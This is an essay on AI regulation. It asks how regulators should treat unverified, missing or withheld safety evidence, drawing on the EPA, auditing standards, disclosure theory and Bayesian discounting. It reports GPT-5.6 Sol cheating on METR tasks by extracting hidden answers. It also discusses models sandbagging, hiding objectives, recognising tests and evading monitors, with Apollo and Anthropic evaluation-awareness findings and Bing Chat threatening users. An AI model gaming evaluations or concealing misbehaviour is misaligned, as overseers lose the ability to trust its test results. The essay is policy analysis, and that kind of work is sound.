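In April 2018, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a much broader exclusion rule for the science behind its own regulations. *Strengthening Transparency in Regulatory Science* (2018) would have required the data behind "pivotal" studies to be publicly available in enough detail for independent validation. A study was pivotal if, for example, it determined how strict a pollution limit should be or how large the estimated benefits were. Courts had sometimes allowed the EPA to rely on non-public data, and the agency stated in a footnote that the new policy would "preclude" this in future.

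A study failed this test if outsiders couldn't get its data, even if nobody suspected fraud. The EPA pointed to the replication crisis, in which researchers could not reproduce many published results, and argued that regulations would be better and more trusted if others could check the science.

Critics feared that the agency would lose good studies for a reason unrelated to their quality. Research on pollution and health often depends on patients' records, which researchers can't simply publish. A comment letter from UCLA School of Law argued that the proposal would stop the EPA from considering relevant science solely because the underlying data were unavailable, and that it ignored important patient privacy protections. UCSF PRHE (2018), a research programme on reproductive health and the environment, objected that the scientific sources the EPA cited did not support the rule.

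The EPA replied that existing techniques could often protect privacy, such as removing identifying details or letting outsiders analyse the data in secure federal centres under confidentiality agreements. The proposal also allowed the EPA Administrator to exempt studies. At a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2018), a supporter argued that these exemptions would let the agency keep using studies it had historically relied on.

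EDGI, a group that monitors environmental data and policy, called the waivers an "egregious loophole" because the Administrator could exempt some studies and not others, perhaps under pressure from industry. Exemptions can keep a strict rule from excluding evidence that most experts consider sound, but unlimited exemptions restore the discretion that the rule was supposed to remove.

After a supplementary proposal in March 2020, the EPA moved from rejecting studies with unavailable data to discounting them. Its final rule, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), took effect on 6 January 2021. It covered a narrower set of data, on how a given dose or exposure affects health or the environment. The rule gave "greater consideration" to pivotal studies with available data but did not categorically exclude any study. The Administrator could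 still grant exemptions case by case, and the rule now included criteria to consider. The EPA noted that researchers who wanted their work to count for more could choose to make their data available, so they still had an incentive to disclose.

E&E News' *Wheeler unveils final rule to limit agency's use of science* quotes Andrew Wheeler, then EPA Administrator, as saying that no study would "automatically be cut out from review". He pointed to Harvard's 1993 Six Cities study, an important basis for federal limits on air pollution. But the former EPA lawyer Kevin Minoli argued that the FDA could never have approved the coronavirus vaccines under such a rule. That comparison fits the 2018 version better than the final one, which reduced a study's weight but did not ban its use.

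The final rule lasted less than four weeks. A federal court in Montana vacated it on 1 February 2021 and sent it back to the EPA, which removed the provisions from its regulations that May under a new administration (EPA, 2021). The rule was not in force long enough to test either the critics' fears or the supporters' assurances.

### Evidence of danger

The FDA's and EPA's rules for excluding evidence favored opposite outcomes. When the FDA excludes a laboratory's results, it removes evidence that a device is safe, and the device stays off the market. Studies like Six Cities are evidence of harm, so excluding them would have weakened the case for limiting pollution. The EPA's test applied in principle to reassuring studies too, but the final rule didn't cover permit proceedings, so a company could still have supported a permit application with private data.

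An AI regulator that applied a single admissibility test to all evidence would have the same problem. Suppose an engineer reports that her employer threw away several failed safety tests before announcing a pass. She can't prove it, because the employer has the records. If the regulator excludes her statement as unverifiable, the employer benefits from refusing access to them, because the regulator can't see the failed tests or consider the allegation that they exist. The regulator would also exclude a customer's report that an AI agent had deleted files if the customer kept no log.

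Deterring fabrication is a weaker reason for excluding bad news than good news, because a developer seldom gains by inventing a failure of its own system. An unverified admission of failure therefore deserves more credence than an unverified claim that the system passed a test. If the regulator had to ignore such admissions, a developer could report a serious problem in a form that nobody can check, then say later that it had told the authorities.

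Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent regulators from ever obtaining it, because companies control much of what outsiders know. For instance, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later see the records. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more proof to delay regulation long after it was needed.

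They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI systems from rules about process, such as duties to register models or report incidents. They don't conclude that regulators should act on every alarm, and they accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence. Their proposals include mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

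Unverified alarms can be false. The alarms about tobacco and fossil fuels were right, but those cases don't show how often similar alarms were wrong. Casper and colleagues quote several sceptics on this point, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from AI as capable as humans. Casper and colleagues answer that mistakes in process rules do little harm. If a registration threshold catches the wrong companies, they fill in some unnecessary paperwork. That seems reasonable for registration, but the paper gives no figures, and an investigation after a false accusation would burden a developer more than a form would.

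The consequences of an unverified alarm depend on how the regulator responds. In an invented example, 300 of the same 1,000 systems are unsafe and 700 are safe. Insiders raise unverified alarms about 30% of the unsafe systems and 5% of the safe ones, which makes 90 true alarms and 35 false ones. If the regulator ignores them all, it misses 90 chances to find an unsafe system. If it bans every system with an alarm, it bans 35 safe ones. If it inspects all 125, it wastes 35 inspections.

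Suppose that competitors start filing complaints, and the share of safe systems that draw an alarm rises from 5% to 20%. The regulator then receives 140 false alarms alongside the 90 true ones, so only 39% are correct. Automatic bans would hit more safe systems than unsafe ones. Inspections would still be worthwhile if the regulator could afford them, because a system with an alarm has a 39% chance of being unsafe, compared with 30% for one picked at random.

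Regulators should exclude evidence they cannot verify when a developer offers it in its own favour. Unverified evidence of danger should be enough to start an inquiry but not to justify a penalty. If an engineer reports a danger, for example, her statement can tell an inspector which test records to ask for, and once the inspector has them, the regulator no longer needs to rely on her word.

Some alarms will remain unresolved even after a thorough inspection. If an employee claims that a model has a hidden objective, the inspector may find nothing and still be unable to rule it out. The regulator has an accusation and a denial, neither of which anyone can verify. If it excludes only the denial, a single untestable accusation could keep a safe system off the market indefinitely. The regulator can reduce that risk by asking the employee for something specific to check, such as a date, a log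 or a training run, and closing the inquiry if this yields nothing.

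## What to assume when evidence is missing or excluded

A regulator still has to decide about an AI system after it excludes a report or when a developer submits nothing on some point. A rule for rejecting evidence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the regulator should assume in place of the evidence.

The regulator can decide using the other evidence in the file, or assume that the missing result was as bad as possible. It can also draw an adverse inference, which means concluding from a developer's failure to supply evidence that the evidence would have been unfavourable. Auditors can also decline to give an opinion.

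### Deciding on the remaining evidence

The simplest option is to decide as though the excluded report had never arrived. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, that left each system with a 70% chance of being safe, below the 80% needed for approval.

The outcome is different if more of the systems are safe to begin with, say 860 of the 1,000. A system with no report then has an 86% chance of being safe, so the regulator approves it. The test in the example fails 5% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones, or 43 safe systems and 112 unsafe ones. A system that failed therefore has only a 43 / 155 ≈ 28% chance of being safe, and the regulator would not approve it if the developer disclosed the failure. The developer can get the system approved by withholding the result.

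A strict rule about which evidence counts can help developers who submit no evidence. The regulator can prevent this by requiring a verified pass before it approves any system, however safe the average system is.

Leaving out doubtful data can also move a result a long way. METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

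| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; outside the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it wasn't a neutral choice. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. A regulator with a strict rejection rule would have to ask whether anyone had verified those scores. If nobody had, the regulator would be replacing one unverified result with another.

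Anthropic also had to turn to other evidence when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card, or safety report. Many of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities are "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that the model lacks a capability but a high score doesn't show that it has it. In biology, the model scored so well on most of the automated tests meant to rule out the need for stricter ASL-4 safeguards that the tests were no longer informative. The company then relied mainly on expert testers and on trials that compared people working with and without the model.

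In one trial, people with access to the model performed about twice as well as those without it, but experts didn't broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic decided that the model didn't need the stricter safeguards, though it warned that the margin for such conclusions was narrowing. A regulator that assumed the worst whenever a rule-out test stopped working would have required those safeguards.

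### Assuming the worst

Under a worst-case rule, the regulator fills each gap with the least favourable value that the rest of the evidence allows. Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the score of a system with undisclosed components, which is a mild version of this rule. The rule removes any reason to hide a bad result, because the regulator already assumes one at least as bad. The regulator also doesn't have to estimate how likely each possible result is.

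However, which value is the worst depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator requires extra security for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the cautious estimate is the one above 270 hours, because underestimating the model could leave a dangerous system poorly guarded. Now suppose a hospital wants to let the same model maintain its software unsupervised, in jobs that would take an engineer 20 hours. The cautious estimate is then 11.3 hours, which suggests that the model would fail at such jobs more often than not.

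Both figures can be used consistently because each guards against the more harmful mistake in its own case. But a rule to "use the conservative estimate" doesn't determine which figure assessors should use unless it also specifies which mistake to avoid. For example, METR's standard method of counting cheating as failure is conservative for the hospital but lenient for the security decision.

A worst-case rule can also leave a developer unable to produce reassuring evidence. METR found it encouraging that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, because this suggested that the monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. It also said it might become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. That possibility is a sensible reason to test the monitoring, but a regulator that always assumed the worst would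 treat every clean record as successful concealment.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify them to outside experts. If the justifications were inadequate, regulators could require development to stop. When a model fails at dangerous tasks in a test, its developer usually concludes that it lacks the ability to do harm. That conclusion assumes that the testers thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks were good substitutes for the real ones, and that the testers got the model to perform at its best.

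They still want developers to run evaluations whose assumptions nobody can justify, because the results can be informative. They object only to using those results to argue that a system is safe. A regulator could therefore act on a test that showed a dangerous ability and ignore one that did not.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some assumptions about misuse, because testers can study what human attackers would do. They see no clear way to show that testers have found the full abilities of a model acting on its own, partly because it might underperform on purpose. For future models, they also think nobody can currently show that warning signs will appear early enough to stop development.

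Applying the rule strictly would halt the development of high-risk systems until the science improved, no matter how open the developers were. That could be the right policy, but only if the possible harm is large enough, so legislators should debate it as a moratorium rather than adopt it as a technical rule about evidence.

### Why silence can be informative

Unlike a worst-case assumption, an adverse inference depends on why the evidence is missing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the main argument for it in 1981. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers, much as a developer can prove a genuine test result to a regulator.

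Suppose each developer has a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer can show the regulator its score or stay silent, but it can't fake a score. Each developer wants the highest rating it can get from the regulator. The regulator can't tell the silent developers apart, so it gives each of them the average score of the silent group.

If everyone stays silent, the average is 0.5. Every developer with a higher score does better by disclosing it. Once they do, the remaining scores run from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now have a reason to disclose. The average falls to 0.125, and the process repeats.

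Suppose all developers with scores below some cut-off *t* stay silent. The regulator rates them at *t*/2, so a developer just below *t* would gain by disclosing. The same is true for any cut-off above 0, so in the end only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure. The regulator gets this result without imposing a penalty, as long as it recognises that the developers who stay silent aren't a random sample.

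The argument holds only if disclosure does the developer no other harm. If disclosing a score also reveals a trade secret, some developers with decent scores will stay silent. Suppose the secret is worth 0.1 on the same scale. At a cut-off score of *t*, disclosure is worth *t* − 0.1 and silence is worth *t*/2. These are equal when *t* = 0.2, so developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent. A regulator can reduce this harm by inspecting the records in confidence, which brings the cut-off back towards 0.

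### Developers who may have no evidence

The argument also assumes that the regulator knows every developer has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not future earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

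The same uncertainty applies to AI developers. Suppose there are 1,000, of whom 500 have a score and 500 never ran the test. The quality of the systems is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. The silent group contains the 500 developers with no score, whose systems have an average quality of 0.5. It also contains the developers with scores below the cut-off *t*. There are 500*t* of these, and their average is *t*/2. At the cut-off, a developer gets the same rating whether it discloses or stays silent:

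(500 × 0.5 + 500*t* × *t*/2) / (500 + 500*t*) = *t*

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. About 207 developers with poor scores therefore stay silent, and the other 293 disclose. The regulator rates all 707 silent developers at 0.41. That rating is too high for the 207 hiding a score, who average about 0.21, and on average too low for the 500 who never had one.

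The regulator can make an adverse inference more accurate by making it harder for developers to claim that no evidence exists. If the law required developers to run the test and keep the results, so that 90% of them had a score, the cut-off would fall to about 0.24. At 99%, it would be about 0.09. The requirement would have this effect even before anyone inspected the records.

### Evidence that nobody can obtain

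Regulators have no basis for an adverse inference when developers cannot produce the evidence. Dye (1986) notes in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. If a regulator asks for proof that a model has no hidden objective, no developer can verifiably announce that it has none. Good developers can't distinguish themselves from bad ones, so both stay silent.

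The original 1,000 systems, of which 700 are safe, show how much depends on the reason for silence. The withholding rates below are invented:

| Why evidence is missing | Safe systems without evidence | Unsafe systems without evidence | Chance that a system without evidence is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers choose to withhold it (10% of safe systems, 60% of unsafe ones) | 70 | 180 | 28% |
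| A privacy law prevents half of all developers from disclosing, and the rest choose as above | 385 | 240 | 62% |
| Nobody can obtain it | 700 | 300 | 70% |

When developers are free to disclose their safety results, silence is strong evidence of a problem. It is weaker evidence when a privacy law also keeps many developers with good results silent. When nobody can obtain the evidence, its absence should not change the regulator's estimate, so a system judged 70% likely to be safe is still 70% likely to be safe. The regulator may still refuse to approve the system, but it should justify the refusal by the remaining uncertainty, not by the developer's failure to provide evidence that nobody could obtain.

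Regulators need to treat lost evidence, such as a missing server log, separately. If they never drew an adverse inference from lost logs, developers would have a reason to delete them. A regulator could draw that inference when the developer had a duty to keep the log and has no good explanation for losing it.

Regulators should limit any inference from missing evidence to the subject of that evidence. If a developer refuses to hand over its record of failed tests, the regulator can infer that the record shows more failures than the developer admitted. It can't infer from the refusal alone that the model has a hidden objective, because the record might contain nothing about that.

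### Adverse inference in lawsuits about AI

People who sue over an AI system often need evidence that the developer holds. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how claimants have to show why they need access to that evidence, which they often can't do without already having access.

The paper covers 24 disputes over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program used in criminal cases. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. The defence could also cite a similar program, FST, whose code another court had ordered its owner to disclose. An audit of that code found an undocumented design choice that later turned out to overstate the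 likelihood of guilt.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for such disputes. The court first asks whether more access would make a difference. It refuses the request if the claimant can already prove its case, or couldn't prove it even with the developer's full access. The court then compares the ratio of benefit to developer risk for the requested access with the same ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. If the request passes, the developer can offer a substitute, such as a supervised search of its data, or accept an adverse inference instead of granting access.

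The first step keeps courts from demanding evidence that would be of no use even to the developer. The option at the end lets a developer protect a valuable secret by conceding the point the evidence would have proved. This can work well in a lawsuit, where the court mainly has to decide who wins.

Regulators should be more careful about accepting a concession in place of access to the evidence. If an AI agent has been deleting customers' files, a concession that the logs are unfavourable doesn't help anyone find the fault. A developer whose logs are much worse than the regulator suspects would also be glad to concede something milder. The regulator therefore needs the power to insist on access when it has to know what went wrong.

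### Giving no opinion

Brundage and colleagues propose drawing adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, along with a fair process for settling disputes. They describe such inferences as consistent with established practice in other fields and cite two financial auditing standards, the international ISA 705 and the American AS 3105. But when evidence is missing, those standards require auditors to limit their opinion or give none, not to conclude that the evidence was unfavourable.

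The text of the international standard, IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, sets out the choices as follows:

| | Problem is material but not pervasive | Problem is material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor finds that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

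In a qualified opinion, an auditor approves the accounts except for a stated matter, while in an adverse opinion, the auditor states that they are wrong as a whole. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) defines a problem as pervasive if, for example, it isn't confined to particular items or could affect a substantial part of the accounts. Under the international standard, an auditor needs sufficient evidence before giving an adverse opinion, so missing evidence alone can't justify one.

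If managers restrict an audit, the auditor first asks them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally informs the company's board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible errors could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws if practicable and otherwise disclaims an opinion. Under *AS 3105* (2017), a standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly restricts the audit.

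The closest thing to an adverse inference is a note in the international standard that a restriction imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. A disclaimer can also hurt a company because investors may assume the worst, but the auditor doesn't draw that inference. Brundage and colleagues' proposal may still be sound, given the disclosure argument, but these standards are weak precedents for it.

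The American standard supports treating withheld evidence differently from evidence that doesn't exist yet. An auditor may have to assess the likely cost of an undecided lawsuit. Conclusive evidence will appear only later, so its absence doesn't automatically count against the company. The auditor asks whether the evidence that is or should be available supports the managers' estimate. But if the managers withheld relevant evidence, or their record-keeping policy led to its loss, the auditor should qualify or disclaim the opinion.

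The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a court will eventually decide the lawsuit but nobody may ever establish whether a model has a hidden objective. Still, a regulator could ask for the equivalent of the managers' estimate. The developer would explain which tests it ran, what they could detect and how much doubt remains. An assessor could check that account even if nobody could prove that the model had no hidden objective.

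Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo said it had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but that the model often said it was being tested. Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A hurried reader might remember only that Apollo found nothing egregious. To avoid this problem, auditors who disclaim an opinion under the American auditing standard are not supposed to list the procedures they performed, since the list might overshadow the disclaimer. AI evaluators should probably still list theirs, because regulators can use the details to decide what to test next. But evaluators could put the disclaimer first and explain why the clean results don't support a conclusion.

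Anthropic ran its own experiments on evaluation awareness, suppressing patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with being tested. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever pattern Anthropic suppressed. But in the blackmail test, signs that the model still recognised the test without saying so remained fairly common. The experiments gave regulators some of the evidence that Apollo lacked, though it came from the developer rather than an outside evaluator.

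*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the release, argues that Apollo's failure to get usable results should have caused alarm but was treated as unimportant. Anthropic's experiments show that the company took evaluation awareness seriously. But a disclaimer is easy to ignore if no rule attaches a consequence to it.

A regulator could require evaluators to state why they reached no conclusion, as the auditing standards already do, and base its response on the reason. If the developer had refused access, the regulator could withhold approval until the developer allowed it. Apollo gave a different reason, and its statement left open the possibility that more experiments would help. A regulator with the power to delay a release could have asked for those experiments before deciding whether the evidence could be obtained.

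## Discounting: giving unverified evidence less weight

A rule that excludes unverified reports also discards the true ones, such as those for the 665 safe systems that passed in the example of 1,000 systems. Under discounting, the regulator keeps unverified reports but gives them less weight than verified ones, and has to work out how much less.

### How misreporting lowers the value of a pass

In that example, 700 of the 1,000 systems are safe, the test passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and the regulator approves any system that is at least 80% likely to be safe. Let *m* be the probability that a developer would report a pass whatever the test showed. Otherwise, the developer reports the result honestly.

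A safe system comes with a reported pass if its developer would claim one regardless, which has probability *m*, or if its developer is honest and the system passes, which has probability 0.95(1 − *m*). These add up to 0.95 + 0.05*m*. The same reasoning for an unsafe system gives 0.20 + 0.80*m*. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass is therefore:

(0.95 + 0.05*m*) / (0.20 + 0.80*m*)

| *m* | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is safe | Clears the 80% threshold? |
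| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.75 | 92% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 85% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 79% | No |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | No |

Even a little misreporting makes a reported pass much weaker evidence of safety, because nearly all safe systems pass anyway and the false passes come mostly from unsafe ones. At *m* = 0.25, misreporting adds about 9 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones to the reported passes.

An 80% chance of safety is odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds are 7 to 3, so a reported pass needs a likelihood ratio of at least 12/7, or about 1.71. Setting the formula equal to 12/7 gives *m* ≈ 0.46. If *m* is higher than that, a reported pass no longer justifies approval.

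A better test can't make up for an untrustworthy reporter. An unsafe system gets a reported pass with probability at least *m*, and a safe one with probability at most 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*m*. At *m* = 0.25, even a perfect test gives a ratio of only 4. A regulator that wanted to be 99% sure the system was safe would need a ratio of about 42 in this example, which an unverified report could provide only if *m* was below about 2.4%.

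The formula assumes that developers of safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to misreport. If only developers of unsafe systems misreport, the break-even value falls slightly, to 0.44. The regulator therefore mainly needs to know how often developers of unsafe systems would misreport.

### The power prior

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a small clinical trial borrows results from an earlier one, because the earlier patients or treatment may have been different. They can give the old data less weight with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of those data to an exponent between 0 and 1. At 0 the old data are ignored, and at 1 they count as much as new data. With an exponent of 0.25, 200 patients from the old trial carry about as much information as 50 from the new one. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* uses a power prior to carry results from one melanoma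 trial, E1684, into the analysis of another, E1690.

A regulator could treat a developer's report in the same way. Raising 4.75 to the power 0.5 gives about 2.2, which puts the chance that the system is safe at 84%, so the regulator approves it. But at *m* = 0.5 the chance was 79%, and the regulator refused. An instruction to give unverified reports "half weight" could therefore lead to approval or refusal, depending on the formula.

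Statisticians have long disagreed about how to choose the exponent. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the value that gives the best predictions on average:

exponent = *d* / (2*ND* + *d*)

Here *N* is the number of old observations, *d* is the number of quantities to estimate, and *D* measures how much the underlying probabilities of the old and new data differ. If *D* is 0, the exponent is 1. Otherwise, the old data are worth at most *d*/(2*D*) new observations, however large *N* is.

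For instance, a developer might offer 1,000 test runs of an earlier version of a model as evidence about a new version. The earlier version failed 5% of the time, and the new one fails 10% of the time. By Reznik's formula, the 1,000 old runs are worth about 29 new ones, and a million would be worth about 30. If a regulator instead discounted each old run by a fixed percentage, there would be no such limit, and a developer could dominate the assessment by submitting enough old runs.

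The regulator doesn't know *D*, because that would require knowing how often the new version fails. Reznik considers an order-of-magnitude estimate good enough, because doubling the best exponent lowers predictive accuracy by only about 0.15 units per estimated quantity. That holds for small errors, but by the same formula, an exponent ten times too large lowers it by about 3.3 units, over 20 times the reduction from doubling.

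Another option is to estimate the exponent from the data, so that the old results count for more when they agree with the new ones. But Pawel, Aust and Held showed in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) that, for common kinds of data, this method never converges on full weight for the old results, even when the two data sets agree perfectly and keep growing.

The FDA lets drug companies choose how to use earlier information in a trial, but asks them to specify and justify that choice in the trial protocol, according to *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of its draft guidance. The factors to consider include the quality and relevance of the information and whether data on individual patients are available. AI regulators could likewise have the discount fixed before the results arrive, so that no one can adjust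 it to get the decision they want. They could also take into account whether raw data are available, which would reward developers who open their records.

### Moving belief to "unknown"

Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence lets an assessor assign some belief to "unknown". Suppose a report, if fully reliable, would justify a belief of 0.9 that a system is safe and 0.1 that it is unsafe. If the assessor thinks the source is only 60% reliable, Shafer's method multiplies both figures by 0.6. The remaining belief goes to "unknown", as *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) describes. The result is 0.54 for safe, 0.06 for unsafe and 0.40 for unknown.

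At a reliability of 0, everything is unknown and the report has no influence, which amounts to rejection. At 1, the assessor accepts the report in full. The power prior gives the same two results at exponents of 0 and 1, and the misreporting formula gives them at *m* = 1 and *m* = 0, respectively. Rejection is therefore the largest possible discount, and a regulator that rejects a report implicitly claims that it would have looked the same whether or not the system was safe.

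Shafer's method has the advantage of showing how much is unknown. A single figure of 50% could mean that good evidence points equally both ways or that there is hardly any evidence, and these call for different responses. But the method may not produce a decision. In the example, the belief in safety lies between 0.54 and 0.94, depending on how the unknown part would turn out, and the 80% threshold falls inside that range. The regulator has to add a rule, such as assuming the worst, which would mean using the lower figure and refusing.

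An extension called contextual discounting lets a source's reliability vary with what is actually true. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) applies it to medical images, where a type of scan may be good at showing one kind of tissue and poor at showing another. A developer's reliability also varies, because it has little reason to lie about a safe system and more reason to lie about an unsafe one. A single reliability score for each developer would hide this lower reliability when the system is unsafe, which is the case that matters most.

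### Lowering certainty by steps

Medical reviewers often discount evidence without calculating a probability. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, they describe their certainty about a result as high, moderate, low or very low. In the definitions reprinted in *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, "high" means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

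*Acute and chronic effects of stretching on balance* lists five reasons for lowering the rating:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- unexplained differences between results
- studies of the wrong people, treatments or outcomes
- too little data
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

Reviewers can also raise the rating, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

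Most of these reasons also apply to AI. Testing a system in conditions unlike those of actual use is like studying the wrong people, and failed test runs that a developer never reported are like unpublished studies. But all five reasons concern genuine studies. A regulator would have to add a sixth, for unverified records. It might lower the rating by one step if the developer could have edited the log, and by two if the only record is the developer's own statement.

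Lowering a rating in steps is easier to explain than using exponents, but it still takes judgement. When studies disagree, reviewers use a percentage called I² to describe how much of the variation in results reflects real differences rather than chance. *The psychological characteristics behind talented soccer players* lowers the rating by one step from 25% and by two above 75%. *Effect of experimental and clinical pain on the spatial distribution* lowers it by only one step, starting at 75%. Evidence with an I² of 50% would therefore lose one step in the first review and none in the second. The two also differ on unpublished studies, which the soccer review deliberately leaves out of its rating. Two AI inspectors could likewise rate the same evidence differently unless the regulator wrote down the cut-offs.

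Reviewers have already tried verbal grades on an AI safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, partly because it did badly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues decided against publishing likelihood ratios for this evidence. They thought the numbers would be "highly subjective", and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate pieces of evidence.

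They used five grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The stealth tests moderately confirmed that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked such stealth in real use. A regulator that discounted the tests by a fixed amount would have missed this difference, because a result's weight depends on what the developer claims it proves. The two reviewers who did the grading said it helped them examine the evidence closely, but its outputs weren't directly useful.

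### Checking the discount itself

All these methods require someone to judge how far to trust a source, and that judgement may be as hard to verify as the original report. For example, *m* describes what developers would do if their systems failed, which they are unlikely to disclose.

If the regulator can compel access, it can estimate *m* by checking a random sample of reported passes against the full records. In the running example, about 15% of reported passes are false at the break-even point, so the regulator could keep relying on reports if it found a much smaller share. But a small sample may be inconclusive. If inspectors check 40 reported passes and find that 4 are false, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The estimate is also based on past developers' reports, and the next developer may be less honest.

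*Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) describes another approach, which treats a source as less reliable the more it conflicts with the others. This needs no access to records, but it would be a poor choice for safety. If five reports from a company are reassuring and one engineer contradicts them, the method gives the engineer the lowest weight.

Sampling doesn't help with tests for hidden objectives, because nobody knows how many models with such an objective would pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a related gap in tests for dangerous capabilities. To weigh a clean result, an assessor needs to know how often the same procedure catches a model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish the catch rate. A model that recognises tests might also evade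 a procedure that catches the reference model every time. An assessor can therefore fully verify that a model passed and still not know how much weight to give the result.

A precise number can hide all this. If an official guesses that *m* is 0.4 and reports an 81.3% chance of safety, a reader might think the figure was measured. It is more honest to calculate the break-even value first and then ask whether *m* is clearly above or below it. If an official is confident that *m* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the chance of safety is between 84% and 89%, which is enough for approval. If *m* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, the range is 77% to 84%, and the regulator should admit that the report isn't enough to decide the case.

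### When a small change reverses the decision

The regulator's yes-or-no choice makes these errors more serious. Raising *m* from 0.45 to 0.47 lowers the chance of safety by less than half a percentage point, from 80.2% to 79.8%, but it moves all of the roughly 850 systems with a reported pass from approval to refusal. If the only evidence is one report and the only choice is to approve or refuse, discounting always leads to the same decision as either accepting the report in full or rejecting it.

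The threshold reflects a judgement about how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Kaur shows how to derive the threshold from that ratio. By that calculation, an 80% threshold implies that a wrongful approval is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If it were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be about 99%, and most unverified reports would be too weak to matter.

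Clinical statisticians have found a stricter version of this problem. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) considers a trial of a drug in 40 children. The researchers want to show that more than 20% of children respond, with at most a 5% risk of declaring success if the true rate is only 20%. To do so, they need at least 13 responders. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults (30%) responded, so the researchers might use the adult data to justify requiring only 12 responders among the children. That would raise the risk of a false success to about 9%. To bring it back below 5%, they would have to require 13 again, so the adult data would make no difference.

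Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues prove that this holds for a large class of common tests and for any way of discounting the outside data, including methods that set the discount by how well the two datasets agree. The adult results are fixed before the children's trial starts, so any rule that uses them is still a rule about how many children must respond, and the best such rule is already known.

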